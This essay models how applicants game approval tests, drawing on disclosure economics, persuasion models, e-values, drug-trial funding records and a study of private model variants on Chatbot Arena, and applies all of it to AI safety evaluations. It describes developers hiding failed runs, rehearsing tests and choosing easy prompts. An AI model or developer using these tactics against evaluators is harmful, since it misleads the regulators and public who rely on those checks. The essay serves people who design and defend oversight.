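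Suppose half of all assets are good and worth 1, and the rest are bad and worth 0. Test A gives a null result half the time and otherwise shows correctly whether the asset is good or bad. Test B works the same way but gives a null result only 20 percent of the time. If buyers expect sellers to use test A, they expect 75 of every 100 sellers to be silent. Of these, 50 have null results, including 25 with good assets, and 25 know that their asset is bad. Buyers therefore pay a silent seller 25/75, or 1/3, and a seller who uses test A earns 0.5 on average. A seller who secretly uses test B can show a good result 40 percent of the time and gets 1/3 otherwise. That averages 0.6, so sellers will abandon test A. If buyers expect test B, they pay a silent seller only 10/60, or 1/6. Switching to test A would then lower the seller's average from 0.5 to 0.375, so sellers stay with test B.

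DeMarzo and colleagues call the price buyers pay a seller who discloses nothing the nondisclosure price. Under their minimum principle, the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule that make this price as low as possible.

The proof starts from the case where buyers know the seller's plan (the test and the disclosure rule). Prices then equal expected values, which must average to the prior mean, so the seller earns the asset's average value under any plan. In equilibrium buyers guess the plan correctly, so the seller earns the same amount.

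Suppose the seller secretly switches to another plan. If buyers noticed, the seller would still earn the average value. Because they don't notice, the seller's earnings differ from that only when it stays silent, since a disclosed result reveals its test. A silent seller receives N, the nondisclosure price of the plan that buyers expect, although its silence deserves N′, the nondisclosure price of the new plan. The gain from switching is

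P(silence under the new plan) × (N − N′)

In the example, the gain from switching to test B is 0.6 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 0.1. Every test can give a null result, so the probability of silence is never zero, and switching is profitable whenever N′ is below N. Buyers can therefore be right about which plan to expect only if no other plan has a lower nondisclosure price.

The principle also determines which results the seller hides. The seller discloses any result that implies a value above the nondisclosure price and hides the rest. The nondisclosure price is the average value of the assets whose sellers stay silent. Hiding a result that implies a value below this average lowers it, and hiding one that implies a value above it raises it, so the average is lowest when sellers hide exactly the results that imply values below it.

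If buyers could see which test a silent seller had used, sellers would earn the same from every test and would skip testing if it cost anything. So in this model, sellers have a reason to test only because their choice of test is hidden.

### How to read silence

DeMarzo and colleagues also work out a case with a noisy test. Assets are again good or bad with equal probability. The test gives a score equal to the asset's value, 1 or 0, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so the error is typically as large as the gap between good and bad. The test gives a null result 2 percent of the time. Sellers disclose every score above −0.93, and buyers pay a seller who discloses no score 19.4 percent of what a good asset is worth, which is also the probability that an asset with a score of exactly −0.93 is good.

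About 12 percent of sellers stay silent, but only 2 percent of all sellers have null results, so five out of six silent sellers are hiding a bad score. Sellers still publish a lot of bad news, because silence looks worse. For example, a score of 0 is typical for a bad asset and implies a 38 percent chance that the asset is good. The seller discloses it because silence would bring in only about half as much.

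Failing to disclose a result hurts a seller less when there are more innocent reasons for it. In another version of the model, testing costs vary across sellers and average 20 percent of a good asset's value. Only 47 percent of sellers take the test, and the nondisclosure price rises from 19.4 to 43.9 percent. To interpret a missing result, an approver should therefore ask how many honest applicants would also have nothing to show.

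The pressure to test is socially wasteful unless buyers use the results to make better decisions. In the noisy-test case, sellers earn 50 percent of a good asset's value on average, the same as if nobody tested. But once buyers expect a test, a seller without one gets 19.4 percent, so sellers would pay up to 31 percent of that value for a test.

### Reliable tests with simple results

Sellers prefer tests that are more reliable, meaning less likely to give a null result, and more informative. Being able to hide bad results works like a financial option. The seller gets a high price after a good result and, after a bad one, the nondisclosure price, which is what buyers pay when they see no result. This option is worth more when results vary more, and a more informative test makes them vary more. If the nondisclosure price stayed the same, sellers with the better test would earn more than their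 assets are worth on average. The nondisclosure price therefore has to be lower for the better test, so that sellers earn only what their assets are worth on average.

Sellers may have to accept less accuracy to get fewer null results. In the worked case, sellers would find a perfectly accurate test that gave a null result 24 percent of the time just as attractive as the noisy test, which gives one 2 percent of the time.

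Sellers have no such reason to report results in detail. Suppose sellers replace their scores with a certificate stating only that the score was above −0.93. The same sellers stay silent as before, so the nondisclosure price doesn't change and sellers earn just as much on average. If the certificate is cheaper to produce or easier to verify, sellers will choose it. But in the worked case, about 95 percent of good assets and 81 percent of bad ones would get the certificate. Buyers would pay 54 percent of a good asset's value for a certified asset, barely more than the 50 percent they would pay if nobody tested, even though the scores themselves would be much more informative.

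As null results become rarer, sellers choose lower pass marks, until a pass may give buyers no information. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator should set a higher pass mark than sellers would.

A private certifier solves only part of this problem. DeMarzo and colleagues study a monopolist that designs the test and charges a fee to take it. In their example with varying costs, the monopolist requires a 46.6 percent chance that the asset is good, compared with 43.9 percent when sellers design the test themselves. But the fee reduces the share of sellers who take the test from 47 to 30 percent.

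### Sellers with private information or other goals

The minimum principle assumes that sellers know no more than buyers before the test and care only about the average price. DeMarzo and colleagues relax both assumptions. First they suppose that some sellers already know their asset probably belongs to a stronger group, while others know theirs belongs to a weaker one. If the two kinds choose different tests, those with bad news still follow the minimum principle. Those with good news choose a test just hard enough that the others would rather not copy them. Hedlund's model gave a similar reason for developers with good news to choose strict tests. DeMarzo and colleagues don't analyze the case where both kinds choose the same test, so their result doesn't show that strict tests will reveal who has good news.

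The paper next considers sellers whose payoff doesn't rise in proportion to the price. A seller who dislikes risk picks an easier test, accepting a lower price after a pass to pass more often. A seller whose payoff rises more and more steeply with the price picks a harder one. This could happen if the seller can always sell the asset elsewhere for a fixed price. If that price is 30 percent of a good asset's value, the 19.4 percent that buyers would pay a silent seller no longer matters, and the pass mark rises to 30 percent. Both changes to the payoff make silence less damaging than in the original model.

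### Why secrecy has opposite effects in the two models

Secrecy makes the developer's test worthless because the developer gets as much credit for passing an easy test as for passing a hard one. In DeMarzo's model, secrecy pushes sellers toward better tests. A seller that shows a good result must also show the test, so it gets little credit for passing an easy one. It can keep a test secret only by withholding the result, and buyers then assume the worst.

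A developer that needs approval could solve its problem by following the sellers' rule and showing the approver the full design behind any pass. It could still hide failures but would gain nothing, because the approver refuses when no result is reported, as it does after a fail. The developer chooses the 26 percent test again and gets its 78 releases, minus those it loses to null results.

When refusal is the default, the approver mainly needs to verify the design of any test the developer reports passing. This holds only if the developer runs a single test. DeMarzo and colleagues leave open what happens when a seller can run several tests and show only the best result. When release is the default, the approver also needs to know about failures, because a developer that says nothing about a failed test can still release.

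### When only part of the design is visible

An approver may see only some features of a test, and revealing more of them can leave the approver worse off. *False Positives and Transparency* (Libgober, 2022) models a researcher who chooses several features of a costly experiment, while the audience sees the result and only some of the features. The audience prefers more informative experiments, but can still be better off if some features stay hidden, even ones that add bias. This can happen if the researcher eases suspicions of bias by improving a feature the audience can see.

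For example, a developer might report how many test runs it did but not how it chose the prompts. An approver that suspects the developer of choosing easy prompts would give little weight to a small test, so the developer might run a large one. If the approver could inspect the prompts, the developer might choose fair ones but run far fewer tests, and the approver could lose more from the smaller sample than it gained from the fairer prompts. Hiding a feature helps the approver only if improving the visible features makes the suspected bias matter less. This may not hold for prompts, because a thousand runs on easy prompts can be as misleading as a hundred. Libgober's result is a reason to be careful with rules that make one feature of a test public and leave the applicant free to cut back on the rest.

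### Hidden choices about the product

An applicant that can hide bad results may also choose a worse product. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) gives an example in which an agent picks one of two projects. One is certain to be worth 4. The other is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, so it is worth 3 on average. An observer doesn't see which project the agent picks. 40 percent of the time, the agent gets proof of the outcome, which it can show or hide. The agent's payoff is the observer's estimate of the project's value.

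If the observer expects the safe project, it values silence at 4. The agent can then gamble secretly, show a 6 when it has proof of success, and stay silent otherwise, which earns it 4.4 on average. The observer should therefore expect the gamble, in which case it values silence at only 2.25. If the agent then switched back to the safe project, it could prove the project's value of 4 only 40 percent of the time and would earn 2.95 on average. The gamble earns it 3, so it keeps gambling, although it would earn 4 if it could commit to the safe project.

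Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the agent's payoff can fall close to half of what the best project would give it, but never below half. They note that DeMarzo's model is equivalent to a special case of theirs in which every project has the same average value. In that case, choosing a riskier project is the same as choosing a more informative test and does no harm, but it does do harm when the riskier project is also worse on average.

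A rival who can disclose evidence about the project reduces the agent's temptation to gamble. The agent still takes too much risk if it is more likely than the rival to have evidence, and is too cautious if the rival is more likely to have it. The agent chooses efficiently when both are equally likely to have evidence.

Agents also favour projects that are more likely to yield evidence. If projects can succeed in more than one way, agents favour the kind of success that is hardest to achieve, even at the expense of an easier kind. An AI developer with the same incentives would favour models that sometimes do something spectacular over models that reliably do well, provided it could keep the failures private. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the size of such effects in practice as an empirical question.

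### Duties to disclose

Requiring applicants to publish every result could help prevent hidden failures, but it may also lead some firms not to run tests at all.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, study the case where testing is free. If sellers have no duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, because it could easily have tested. This pushes sellers to test and disclose what they find. If sellers must disclose any test result, buyers can infer that a silent seller didn't test, so they pay it the average price. A seller that dislikes risk then has a reason not to test. In the noisy-test case above, sellers would pay up to 31 percent of a good asset's value for a test. A fully enforced duty to disclose would reduce that amount to zero.

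*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) adds testing costs that differ between firms. Each firm sells a product that may harm its customers, and can pay to learn how much harm to expect. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and hide bad news. Consumers are only somewhat wary of a silent firm, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that discovers a serious risk must announce it and lose sales. Testing is then worth less to firms, so fewer of them test.

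Given what firms already know, mandatory disclosure is better for society because it warns consumers about harmful products. But voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, so consumers hear more good news and buy more of the products that turn out to be safe. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better overall. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news is worth more than the bad news that firms hide, as long as the extra testing isn't too expensive.

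The two rules work equally well under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm their products cause. Consumers don't need to know the risks, because they always receive compensation, and prices reflect what firms know. If firms are liable only for carelessness, they take enough care to avoid paying, and the choice between the rules is the same as without liability. The result for strict liability may not apply to an AI developer, because it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

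A duty to disclose would do no damage if the regulator could also control how much firms test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that regulators know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A disclosure duty also works only if the government can find out, at least sometimes, what a firm knows.

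The effect of a disclosure duty on AI developers depends on whether untested models can be released by default. If the approver refuses untested models, a developer has to run a test with or without the duty, although the duty may still discourage additional tests for the developer's own use. If release is the default, developers already have little reason to test, so a regulator that imposes a disclosure duty should also set rules on how they test.

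### What happens in the laboratory

These predictions assume that people reason well about what applicants can hide. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested this with 384 New York University undergraduates, each of whom played 25 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. The figures here come from their 2019 working paper, which analyzes the last ten rounds.

In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. The sender first announced a plan that set the probability of each message for each color, then learned the color and could secretly change the plan. The announced plan determined the message 20, 80 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the session. In half of the sessions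 senders could lie about the color, and in the rest they could only tell the truth or send a message that revealed nothing.

The table shows how informative the senders' messages were, measured by the correlation between the color of the ball and the guess that a receiver using Bayes' rule would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed the color.

| Chance that the announced plan applied | Truth or silence: predicted | Truth or silence: observed | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed |
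|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

A binding plan makes messages more informative when senders can lie, because receivers would otherwise have no reason to believe them, but less informative when senders can't lie. Suppose a sender who can't lie wants a receiver to guess that a ball is red, and blue balls are twice as common as red ones. Without a binding plan, the sender will always show a red ball, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue. With one, the sender can do better by staying silent for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Red and blue are then equally likely when the sender is silent, which is enough for a receiver using Bayes' rule to guess red.

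The students' behavior changed in the predicted direction under both rules, but by less than the theory says it should. With a fully binding plan, the two rules should have given the same result, yet messages were much more informative when lying was impossible. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness". Roughly 30 percent of the plans in the 80 percent sessions came from senders who ignored that their announcement would usually bind them. When these senders could lie, they announced that they would always claim red, which told the receiver nothing. When they couldn't lie, they announced that they would show every red ball, which told the receiver almost everything. A rule against misreporting may therefore do more good in practice than the theory predicts. A company with lawyers and statisticians would probably make this mistake less often than students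 playing for $2 a round.

Receivers paid close attention to an announced plan that was binding and largely ignored one that applied only 20 percent of the time. They didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they didn't reliably guess red when the odds only just favored it. A sender facing these receivers would have earned the most by revealing more than the theory recommends, with an informativeness of about 0.60 instead of 0.50 when lying was allowed. Real applicants may likewise do better with a test that takes the approver well past its threshold.

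People are often worse at interpreting silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which restaurants disclosed hygiene grades, and food companies disclosed nutrition information, less fully than unravelling predicts. The buyers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model always assume the worst about silence, so the model probably underestimates how much real applicants gain by hiding bad results. A regulator that sees many applications, and later learns how the products turned out, is more likely to become suspicious enough of silence than a customer reading a single company's announcement.

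## Handling applicants who repeat tests or stop when the result suits them

In most of the models so far, the applicant runs one test. Real applicants can run another trial or batch of prompts, or test another version of the product, and decide after each result whether to go on. If every result is public, an applicant that can stop whenever it likes does no better than one that designs a single test. But if the applicant can hide bad runs and show a good one, the approver may learn almost nothing from a pass.

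### When every result is public

Suppose again that the approver is 70 percent confident that a model is safe and needs 90 percent to approve it. The developer now has a fixed test, and each run gives weak evidence that the model is safe or unsafe. Both sides see each result as it arrives, so the developer can only choose when to stop.

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, worked out how much this choice is worth. (They published the paper in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*.) The approver's posterior moves up and down as results come in. The developer stops when the posterior reaches an upper level pH, or gives up when it falls to a lower level pL. Posteriors must still average to the prior p, so if q is the chance of reaching the upper level first,

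q × pH + (1 − q) × pL = p, which gives q = (p − pL) / (pH − pL)

A developer that never gives up has a lower level of essentially 0, so its chance of approval is 78 percent (0.7/0.9). The best single test gives the same chance and also lets through 26 percent of dangerous models. A developer that gives up when the posterior falls to 40 percent has a 60 percent chance of approval (0.3/0.5), and gets 77 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones approved. In both cases the approver gains nothing, because the developer always stops at the point where the approver is indifferent.

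The accuracy of each run changes how quickly the developer reaches one level or the other, but it doesn't change these chances. A more accurate run is more likely to point the right way, but it moves the posterior further when it points the wrong way, and the two effects cancel.

Brocas and Carrillo get this result by assuming that each run moves the posterior only slightly. Larger moves help the approver because the developer can't stop exactly at the threshold. If each run is right nine times in ten, one favourable result takes the approver from 70 percent to 95 percent. The chance of approval falls to 73 percent, only 11 percent of dangerous models are approved, and the approver gains 40 per hundred models instead of nothing. An approver could get a similar effect by requiring developers to run tests in large batches and finish each batch.

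A duty to publish doesn't prevent applicants from stopping when the results suit them. *Too much information?* (2008), a press summary of the research, gives the example of a drug company that has to publish every study of a new drug. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company can skip the follow-up trials. The approver can't treat the skipped trials as a bad sign, as it would a withheld result, because the company knows no more than the approver does.

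The approver does better if it can check models itself. Suppose a check that always reveals whether a model is safe lowers the approver's payoff by 0.45, on a scale where releasing a safe model adds 1 and releasing a dangerous one subtracts 9. If the approver is 90 percent confident that a model is safe, its expected loss from a dangerous release is 0.9, so it would run the check. At 95 percent, the expected loss is only 0.45, and the check no longer brings a net gain. The developer therefore keeps testing until the approver is 95 percent confident. The developer's chance of approval falls to 74 percent, and the approver gains 37 per hundred models without ever running the check. The developer can't compensate by loosening its test, as it could with the weak check in the earlier release example, because this check is always right. Brocas and Carrillo find the same pattern in their model,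 where the approver gains more when the check lowers its payoff by less.

### When testing takes time

Brocas and Carrillo assume that testing is free and instant. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, add a cost of delay that rises at least in proportion to the time spent. Their applicant watches a continuous stream of noisy evidence and chooses when to stop and how much noise to add before passing the evidence on.

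If the approver never learns faster than it would from the full stream of results, the applicant provably can do no better than to pass everything on unchanged and persuade through its choice of when to stop. Adding noise slows the approver's learning, so it takes longer to reach the same posteriors. It also makes the time needed less predictable, which hurts an applicant whose costs rise more and more steeply over time.

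Their formula for the average testing time explains why applicants give up:

average time = (2/κ²) × (average of Ψ at the final posterior − Ψ at the prior), where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here κ measures how strong the signal is compared with the noise. A developer that gives up when the posterior falls to 40 percent tests for 1.5/κ² on average. One that continues until the posterior falls to 1 percent tests for 4.1/κ² on average, nearly three times as long, and raises its chance of approval from 60 to just under 78 percent. Never giving up would take infinitely long on average, so any real developer gives up on some safe models.

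Urgun and Whitmeyer also consider an approver that can decide when to stop. Under a slightly stronger condition, any outcome with added noise has a faster, fully open version that is better for both sides.

### When the developer can hide runs

Suppose instead that the developer runs the 26 percent test three times in private and reports a pass if it gets one. A safe model always passes. A dangerous model fails all three runs only if it fails each one, so its chance of getting through is

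1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 0.59

After a reported pass, the approver should then be about 80 percent confident that the model is safe (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.59)), compared with 90 percent if the pass came from a single run. After ten hidden runs, 95 percent of dangerous models get through, and a pass raises the approver's confidence only from 70 to 71 percent.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a test's prompts never touch on a danger, every run will miss it, so repeating the test makes no difference. Hidden repeats do the most damage when chance plays a large part in each result, or when the developer varies the test between runs.

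An approver that expects hidden runs will refuse a model that passes the 26 percent test, so the developer loses its 78 releases unless it uses a stricter test. If the approver knows that the developer can run three tests, a test that passes 9.5 percent of dangerous models each time lets the same 26 percent through overall. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* shows that this can work even if the approver doesn't know how many runs the developer could make. Suppose half of all developers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. If they all use a test that passes 15 percent of dangerous models and show a pass whenever they get one, 26 percent of dangerous models get through overall. If there were no hidden runs, a pass would justify 94 percent confidence that the model is safe, but the approver correctly lowers this to 90 percent to allow for them.

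Stricter runs solve the developer's problem here because approval is a yes-or-no decision, so a developer that has reached the threshold has no reason to test further. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study an applicant that runs one public test and may then run more in private. They show that the private tests can hurt the applicant when the approver has an option between approval and rejection.

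For example, suppose the approver refuses a model that is less than one third likely to be safe, allows a limited release up to two thirds, and allows a full release above that. The developer values a limited release at 2 and a full release at 3, and the prior probability that the model is safe is 25 percent. The developer's best public test moves the approver's estimate to either 0 or one third, for an average payoff of 1.5. But after winning a limited release, the developer has a reason to run a perfect test in private and publish the result only if it proves the model safe. The approver knows this, so it treats silence as a bad sign and may refuse even a limited release. The developer can end up with less than 1.5, though never less than the 0.75 it would get by revealing everything.

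Dai and colleagues find that this happens only if the approver is unsure how many extra tests the developer could run. If the approver knows the limit is three, the developer can prove it has hidden nothing by running three meaningless tests and publishing them all.

### What still persuades when runs are hidden

A limit on the number of runs or a cost for each run helps keep a reported pass informative. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study an applicant that can run as many tests as it likes, pays for each one and shows only the good results. Each run has a fixed accuracy and can give a false pass or a false fail. If runs are free, the applicant can't persuade the approver at all, because it would keep going until it had enough passes whether or not its claim was true.

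If tests cost money, an applicant whose early tests fail becomes pessimistic and gives up. Passes therefore have some value as evidence, because applicants with false claims are more likely to give up. The approver can make giving up more likely by asking for more passes. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's examples, the prior probability that the claim is true is 50 percent, and each test is right seven times in eight.

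| Value of approval, in units of the cost of one run | Passes required | When the applicant gives up | Chance of approval | Approver's posterior after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | After one fail | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 2 | After a fail on the first run, or two fails following a pass | 45% | 97% |
| 6 | 1 | After two fails | 61% | 81% |
| 6 | 2 | After a fail on the first run, or three fails following a pass | 46% | 95% |

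A pass is weaker evidence when the applicant has more at stake, because that applicant will have tried harder to get it. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a big company with the same evidence. An applicant with very high stakes needs many passes to be persuasive. If approval is worth 1,000 times the cost of a run, the applicant would keep going until it had any number of passes up to 125, so fewer than that prove nothing. It would still start testing if the approver asked for 218. Such an applicant can't persuade an approver that can only look at a short list of results.

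Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, let the applicant design each run as well. They find that when testing is hidden rather than public, the applicant is less likely to be approved and the approver is better informed. The approver's decisions also improve as the applicant's stakes rise.

In a simple version of the release example, each run of the test costs 5 percent of what a release is worth. If the test passes 26 percent of dangerous models, a developer that fails knows its model is dangerous, but it will keep trying until it passes because each try has a 26 percent chance of success. The approver should therefore ignore a pass on that test. If the test passes only 5 percent of dangerous models, another try is worth no more than it costs, and the developer has no reason to make one. With this test, the developer gets about 71 releases per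 hundred models instead of 78, and the approver gains about 56 instead of nothing. If a release were worth twice as much, the developer would need a test that passes only 2.5 percent of dangerous models.

The two papers therefore differ on whether high stakes are bad for the approver, and the answer depends on whether the applicant can make a run as strict as it likes. AI developers can't do this for most of the dangers they test for, and their runs cost little compared with the value of a release, so Felgenhauer and Schulte's less encouraging result is the better guide.

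### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores AI models by user votes. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised a provider's score by about 100 points.

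Private testing can be defended as ordinary product development if the company tests several versions and releases the one that scores best. Some of the higher score then reflects a better model. The rest is luck, which depends on how noisy the scores are. If ten versions were equally good and each score was typically off by 10 points, the best score would be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions it would be about 20 points too high. A gain as large as 100 points therefore suggests either very noisy scores or versions that really differ. The defense fails if the company releases a different version, and Singh and colleagues point out that the leaderboard doesn't guarantee that customers can use the version it ranks.

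Repeated testing also gives a company data about the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30 percent. In one of their experiments, raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A model trained this way may score higher on the leaderboard without being much better at anything else.

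Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of their own models less often than its rivals. They say their questions to the organizers partly prompted a December 2024 policy statement promising to show models at a consistent rate, and that they still saw disparities afterward. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their estimates, but the problem with hiding scores is clear without those estimates.

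They recommend that the organizers permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities would have the opposite incentive, to run several versions or sets of prompts and report the lowest score.

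### Registering tests and reporting every run

If developers have to register a test before running it, the approver knows which run counts. In the example with three hidden runs, this lowers the share of dangerous models that get through from 59 percent back to 26 percent.

Registration doesn't stop a developer from rehearsing a test in private. Suppose a developer has three sets of prompts, chosen independently, each of which misses 26 percent of dangerous models and gives the same result every time it is run on the same model. The developer can try all three and register one that its model passed. The registered run will then give the same result, so 59 percent of dangerous models get through, as before. A drug company can't easily rehearse a trial that needs thousands of patients, but an AI developer may be able to rehearse a test overnight.

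Registration may also push applicants toward worse behaviour. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, models a researcher who can either run many private experiments or fake a result. Registration discourages searching for a good result by trial and error, but can lead the researcher to fake studies, which is more harmful. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that registration makes it harder to bury disappointing results, but argues that it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. Developers likewise want approval just as much after registering a test.

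A duty to report every run deals with hidden repeats. If the approver sees two fails and a pass, it can work out what they mean together. But the developer can still stop when the results suit it, as Brocas and Carrillo describe. As with other duties to disclose, the developer may also test less, an effect Herresthal (2020) warns of among drug companies that have promised to register their trials and report the outcomes.

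The duty also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9 percent of the trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. Drug trials are hard to keep secret because they involve hospitals and patients. An AI company can more easily hide a test that takes a few hours of computing, and it may have arguable reasons for not counting a run, such as an interruption or a small change to the model.

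### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

Even when every result is public, the usual statistics can mislead an approver if the applicant chooses when to stop. Drug regulators and scientists often rely on the p-value, the probability of getting results at least as strong as those observed if the applicant's claim were false. A common rule is to accept a claim when the p-value is below 5 percent, but this limits false passes to 5 percent only if the applicant fixes the size of the test in advance. An applicant with a false claim who checks the p-value after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops as soon as it falls below 5 percent, will pass about 19 percent of the time. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) links much of science's recent trouble with unreliable findings to such practices.

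Their alternative is the e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the applicant's claim is false. It can be understood as the payout from a $1 bet on the claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were false. A bettor can't expect to make money if the claim is false, so a large win is evidence that it is true. The idea is nearly a century old, but statisticians have used the name for only about five years.

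Suppose a safe model passes 80 percent of runs and a dangerous one passes 50 percent. The e-value starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each fail multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a dangerous model, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the average e-value never rises above 1. Seven passes in a row give an e-value of about 27, as do nine passes and one fail.

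A running score like this is an e-process if it is still a valid e-value whenever the applicant stops, whatever rule it uses to decide. E-processes obey Ville's inequality. If the claim is false, then for any level a,

P(the e-process ever reaches a) ≤ 1/a

An approver that requires a score of 20 will therefore approve at most 5 percent of dangerous models, even if developers can test as long as they like and stop as soon as they reach 20.

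The same inequality explains the developer's 78 releases. To raise the approver's confidence from 70 to 90 percent, the evidence must raise the odds of safety from 7:3 to 9:1, a factor of 27/7, or about 3.9. By Ville's inequality, at most 7/27 of dangerous models, or 26 percent, can ever produce evidence that strong. With an e-process, the developer can still choose when to stop, but the approver knows the most the developer can gain by doing so. A score of 20 would raise the same approver's confidence to 98 percent.

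E-processes don't detect hidden runs. A developer that starts over twice and reports only its best run can get up to 14 percent of dangerous models past a required e-value of 20. If it reports all three runs, the approver can average them, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. Values of 30, 0 and 0 average 10, which is below the required 20.

The guarantee also depends on the approver correctly estimating how often a dangerous model passes. A more careful statistical method can't correct for a test that is easier than the approver assumed. If the developer chooses easy prompts, so that a dangerous model passes 70 percent of runs instead of the expected half, its score tends to grow and will reach 20, or any other level, with enough tests.

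### Making false claims unprofitable

E-values can also help a regulator decide how to reward applicants. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) study a regulator that lets an applicant pay a fixed cost, generate data over time and receive a reward that depends on the data. The reward could be money, a licence or access to part of a market. They ask which rewards ensure that no applicant with a false claim can expect to profit, no matter when it stops.

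When the regulator pays the reward at the end, the scheme deters every false claim if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. This extends an earlier result by Stephen Bates and colleagues, who showed that rewards based on a single set of data must be e-values multiplied by the entry cost.

Paying rewards during testing is harder, because the evidence may weaken after the applicant has been paid. Chugg and colleagues suggest fixed payments the first time the evidence reaches certain levels. By Ville's inequality, an applicant with a false claim reaches level a with a probability of at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level gives them at most r/a on average. If these amounts add up to no more than the entry cost, such an applicant won't profit on average.

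For example, if entry costs $10 million, the regulator could pay $2 million when the evidence reaches 2, another $4 million at 4 and another $64 million at 8. An applicant with a false claim would collect at most 2/2 + 4/4 + 64/8 = $10 million on average, which only covers its entry cost. An applicant with a true claim has a much better chance of reaching 8, so it can expect a profit if the claim is strong enough and the evidence builds up quickly. If the evidence builds up too slowly, even an honest applicant may not find the scheme worthwhile, because later payments are worth less to it.

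The scheme deals with repeated attempts by charging for each one. An applicant who enters three times with a false claim pays the entry cost three times and still can't expect to profit. The scheme doesn't deal with private rehearsals, which the applicant can run without entering.

For AI, the main obstacle is the size of the entry cost. If a release is worth $1 billion to a developer, and the approver allows it at an evidence level of 20, entry has to cost at least $50 million to guarantee that a false claim isn't profitable. Raising the evidence level to 200 would reduce that to $5 million, but would require much more testing of safe models. Chugg and colleagues mention a more modest use of similar methods by Velasevic and colleagues, who design contracts that protect customers of an AI service from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

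## Checking test designs for built-in advantages: the record of industry-funded drug trials

An applicant that registers a single test and reports every result can still have an advantage, because it chose what the test would compare and measure. Drug companies have made these choices for decades, and their trials are the best evidence of how much such choices can help an applicant. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites estimates that industry pays for 70 percent of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

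The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research. The review combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind these papers at more than 8,000. Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The data on harms were too limited to show a difference either way.

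Medical reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist of known sources of bias, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. Company trials did as well as the others on most of the checklist, and the review's 2018 journal version reports that they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was taking which drug. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the checklist can't explain the gap. Either companies test better drugs, or their advantage comes from choices the checklist leaves out.

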